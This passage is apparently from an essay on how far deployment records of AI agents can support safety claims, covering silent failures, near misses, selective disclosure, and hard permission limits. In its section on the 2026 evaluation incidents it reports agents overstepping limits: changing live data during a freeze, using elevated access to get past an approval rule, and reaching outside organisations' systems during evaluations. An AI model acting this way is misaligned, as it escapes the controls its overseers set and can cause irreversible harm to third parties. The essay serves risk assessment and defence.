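| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to reduce delays | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
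| Bug in a caching change, meant to clear older reasoning from idle sessions so that they resumed faster | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction telling the model to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic had tested the first change and found only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users noticed a larger drop. Each change affected a different group of sessions at a different time, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic says that at first it had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation, and that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

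The complaints were about the quality of the work, and these accounts don't mention any accidents. But a harness change could also affect whether an agent checks a record before deleting it. A customer who stayed on one model and logged only its version would have recorded no change.

An agent's users change over time. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. New users may bring tasks that earlier users never tried, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Attackers also adapt, so a filter that blocked malicious text in the past may miss new attacks.

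A good record can make people less careful. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less is sensible if the agent needs less help. But suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions in a million, and users catch nine. If they check less after a year with few problems and catch only five, the number of uncaught harmful actions rises from one to five even though the agent hasn't changed.

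The best way to update ageing deployment evidence is to repeat a fixed set of tests, including planted faults, whenever the model, harness or tools change, and to release the change to a few users first. This restores much of the evidence's value for the failures those tests cover. It can miss other failures, as the Claude Code episode shows, so the company also needs to record which sessions received which change. It can then compare sessions with and without the change when complaints arrive.

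### Silent failures

A clean record means only that nobody noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a report that an agent caused no harm. If an agent deletes the wrong Maria Lopez's account and she shops only once a year, she may not find out for months.

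If people notice only a share *d* of failures, the bound from the rule of three becomes 3/(*nd*). Suppose the retailer notices only one wrong deletion in ten. Its 10,000 apparently clean runs are then compatible with up to 3,000 wrong deletions in the next million runs, ten times as many as if it noticed every one.

Planting faults deliberately is the best way to estimate *d*. The retailer can create fake customer accounts, delete some and count how many of the deletions its monitoring detects. If it detects 45 of 50, *d* is about 0.9, and the retailer regains most of the lost certainty. But the estimate applies only to the kind of fault planted. Testing with wrong deletions doesn't measure how often staff would notice that the agent had given a customer bad advice.

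### What near misses can add

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose a check stops 20 wrong commands in 10,000 runs, and tests with planted errors show that it misses one in 100. About 0.2 wrong commands would get through in 10,000 runs, or about 20 in a million. This estimate is far more useful than the limit from accident counts alone, since 10,000 runs without an accident show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than about 300 in a million. The estimate assumes that the check misses real errors about as often as planted ones, which may not be true of errors nobody thought to plant.

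Near misses are also informative when the protection was accidental. The retailer's database rejected the wrong deletion on 14 September only because that customer had an order in transit. If one customer in ten has an order in transit at any time, about nine wrong deletions will get through for each one the database rejects.

These calculations require complete logs, in which software records every blocked command. Voluntary reports aren't enough, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA, which collects voluntary safety reports from aviation, says these reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or to establish a stable trend. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance similarly advises against using voluntary reports to decide how common a side effect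 is. Shared near-miss reports therefore help companies learn which failures are possible, but are of almost no use for estimating a failure rate.

### What companies choose to disclose

Most public knowledge about agent failures comes from the companies that built or used the agents. They decide what to publish, and legal risk and competition give them reasons to stay silent. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini already called for ways to counter "market-driven incentives to secrecy" about how software performs, and regretted how little of the previous 20 years' experience anyone had documented.

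Honest disclosure can still mislead. If a company described every failure it had fixed but none that it hadn't, readers would learn mostly about problems with known solutions. The incident collections are also selective, which adds to this bias. Removing duplicate reports doesn't help, because the number of undisclosed events remains unknown.

When companies give competing accounts of an incident, an independent investigation is the best way to establish the cause. An outsider with access to the logs of PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could probably settle most of the open questions about what caused that deletion, such as whether Cursor's guardrails were on. But investigating one case wouldn't show how many other customers had the same problem. To find that out, investigators would need companies' permission to choose cases at random from complete records.

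Even a cooperative company cannot detect some failures. Sidhu and colleagues note that when harm is spread thinly across many people, the developer and the deployer may both be unable to detect it, and it comes to light only if those affected report it. An investigator who looks only at the company's logs would also miss it.

### Fixes without a comparison group

After a failure, companies usually repair the system for everyone at once. This is often the responsible choice, but it leaves no unrepaired group for comparison. Suppose a company's agents send eight wrong refunds in May. The company adds a check, and in June there are four. If the check did nothing and the underlying rate stayed the same, a fall at least that large would still happen about 19% of the time. Companies also tend to act after unusually bad months, which are likely to be followed by better ones anyway.

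A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most methods for predicting reliability assume that fixes work, or at least that the effects of failed fixes average out. They consider this assumption unsafe for critical software, because there is no limit to the damage a bad fix could do. Confidence can be restored only after the software has run for a long time without a failure from the fix, so each repair partly restarts the count of failure-free runs.

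When failures are common and mild enough to tolerate for a while, a company can test a repair by giving it to a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups. When failures are severe, it would be wrong to leave half the customers unprotected for the sake of the statistics. The company can instead plant faults in a safe copy of the system and run it with and without the repair. This gives good evidence of whether the repair stops the fault it was written for, but weaker evidence of what else it changes.

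### The uses that averages hide

A low overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in one type of use. If an agent fails in one of every 100,000 runs, and all the failures happen in a medical use that makes up 1% of the runs, the failure rate there is one in 1,000. A record with no failures can hide such differences too. If 100 of the retailer's 10,000 clean runs involved business customers with unusual accounts, the upper bound on the failure rate for those customers is 3/100, or 3%.

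An average can miss changes in the cases that matter most. In Anthropic's usage data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed between late 2025 and early 2026. Over roughly the same period, turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, an increase in unsupervised work that the median did not reflect.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API, and no other field had more than a few percent. The groups of actions with the highest risk scores included moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory and retrieving patients' medical records. Anthropic could not tell which of the risky actions were simulated. It also warns that reassuring averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier".

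Counting runs and failures separately for each kind of use shows some of the differences that an average failure rate hides. The least common uses, which are often the newest and riskiest, will have too few runs to give a useful rate. For those, a company has to rely on tests and on limits to what the agent can access.

### Could anyone have foreseen the 2026 evaluation incidents?

During evaluations by AI companies in 2026, agents reached the systems of outside organisations. These events are a fair test of how much ordinary usage data can predict.

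Someone who studied earlier deployments could have predicted the general kind of failure. In 2025, Replit's agent changed live data during a freeze, and Amazon's used an engineer's elevated access to get past an approval rule. It was reasonable to expect that a more capable agent would sometimes go beyond its instructions if its task was difficult and nothing blocked it.

Usage data could not have shown when this would happen, how often, or whom it would affect. People mostly ask coding agents to fix bugs and build features, so millions of successful sessions are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when its task is to break into a computer. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about any software tested in one environment and used in another.

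Checking the test machines directly would have been more useful than deployment experience. An engineer could have found the live internet connection on Anthropic's test machines by trying to reach an outside address before the evaluation began, without knowing anything about how the agent would behave.

### Limits that need no failure rate

The retailer can make a stronger safety argument from the agent's permissions than from any record of runs without incident. If the agent's credential gives access only to the account of the customer who logged in, the agent can't use it to delete anyone else's account. This is true from the first run, and it doesn't depend on which model the retailer uses, how careful its staff are, or whether an email contains malicious instructions.

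Relying on a limit instead of on the agent's behaviour leaves doubt about whether the limit works. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a mathematical proof about software covers a written description of the system, which may differ from the real system or its surroundings. Anthropic's traffic filter for Cowork had such a gap. The agent may also have another credential that nobody remembers.

These doubts are easier to resolve than doubts about a model because a permission check can be a few dozen lines of code that one person can read and test completely. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between showing that software rarely fails and showing that it probably has no faults. The second approach suits small, simple programs but not a language model, whose possible inputs nobody can list.

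For harms that require the blocked access, a hard limit provides nearly all the assurance that deployment experience cannot, provided that someone tests the limit and retests it whenever the agent gets a new tool. It gives no assurance that the agent won't do harm within its permissions, such as giving a customer wrong advice, but it can still cap the damage. If each run can affect only one record, 300 failures can damage at most 300 records, rather than whole databases.

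### A decision guide

A company can begin by deciding what failure rate it could accept and calculating how long it would take to show that the agent's rate is lower. The retailer handles 50,000 deletions a month. The table assumes that the retailer notices every wrong deletion and that the agent does not change.

| | Deletion is permanent | Staff can reverse it for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions the retailer could accept | One a year, or 1 in 600,000 | One a month, or 1 in 50,000 |
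| Clean deletions needed (3 divided by that rate) | 1.8 million | 150,000 |
| Time needed | Three years | Three months |

If the retailer notices only half of its wrong deletions, both times double. Collecting evidence for three years is unrealistic because the model and harness will change long before then, but three months might be possible. Making the deletion reversible therefore reduces the damage and makes the required evidence more feasible to collect.

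Deployment experience alone is enough when failures are frequent enough to count, people notice them quickly, they are easy to reverse, and the agent and its work stay much the same. For example, when an agent drafts replies for staff to edit, staff see each mistake, and a few weeks of records show whether the drafts save time. The company should start counting mistakes again after a significant update to the agent.

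Deployment experience needs support from other evidence when a failure would be serious but limited, when the relevant situation is rare, or when people might not notice the failure. The retailer's deletions are one example, since shared names are rare. Before it lets the agent work unattended, the retailer should plant faults to measure what its monitoring misses, test the credential limit, practise restoring an account, and release the change in stages. Clean runs can then support the case for unattended work, but they shouldn't be the main evidence.

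Waiting for experience is unacceptable when the first failure could be irreversible and severe, or when it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Examples are an agent that could change medication orders across a hospital, or one that practises breaking into computers on a machine that might be connected to the internet. A company should enforce and test hard limits before the first run, and have someone independent check them. If it can't limit the harm, it shouldn't give the agent that access. The one alternative Littlewood and Strigini allow is to accept a less demanding safety requirement, at least at first. They regard that as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, so the company shouldn't make it alone or claim that its clean record has settled it.
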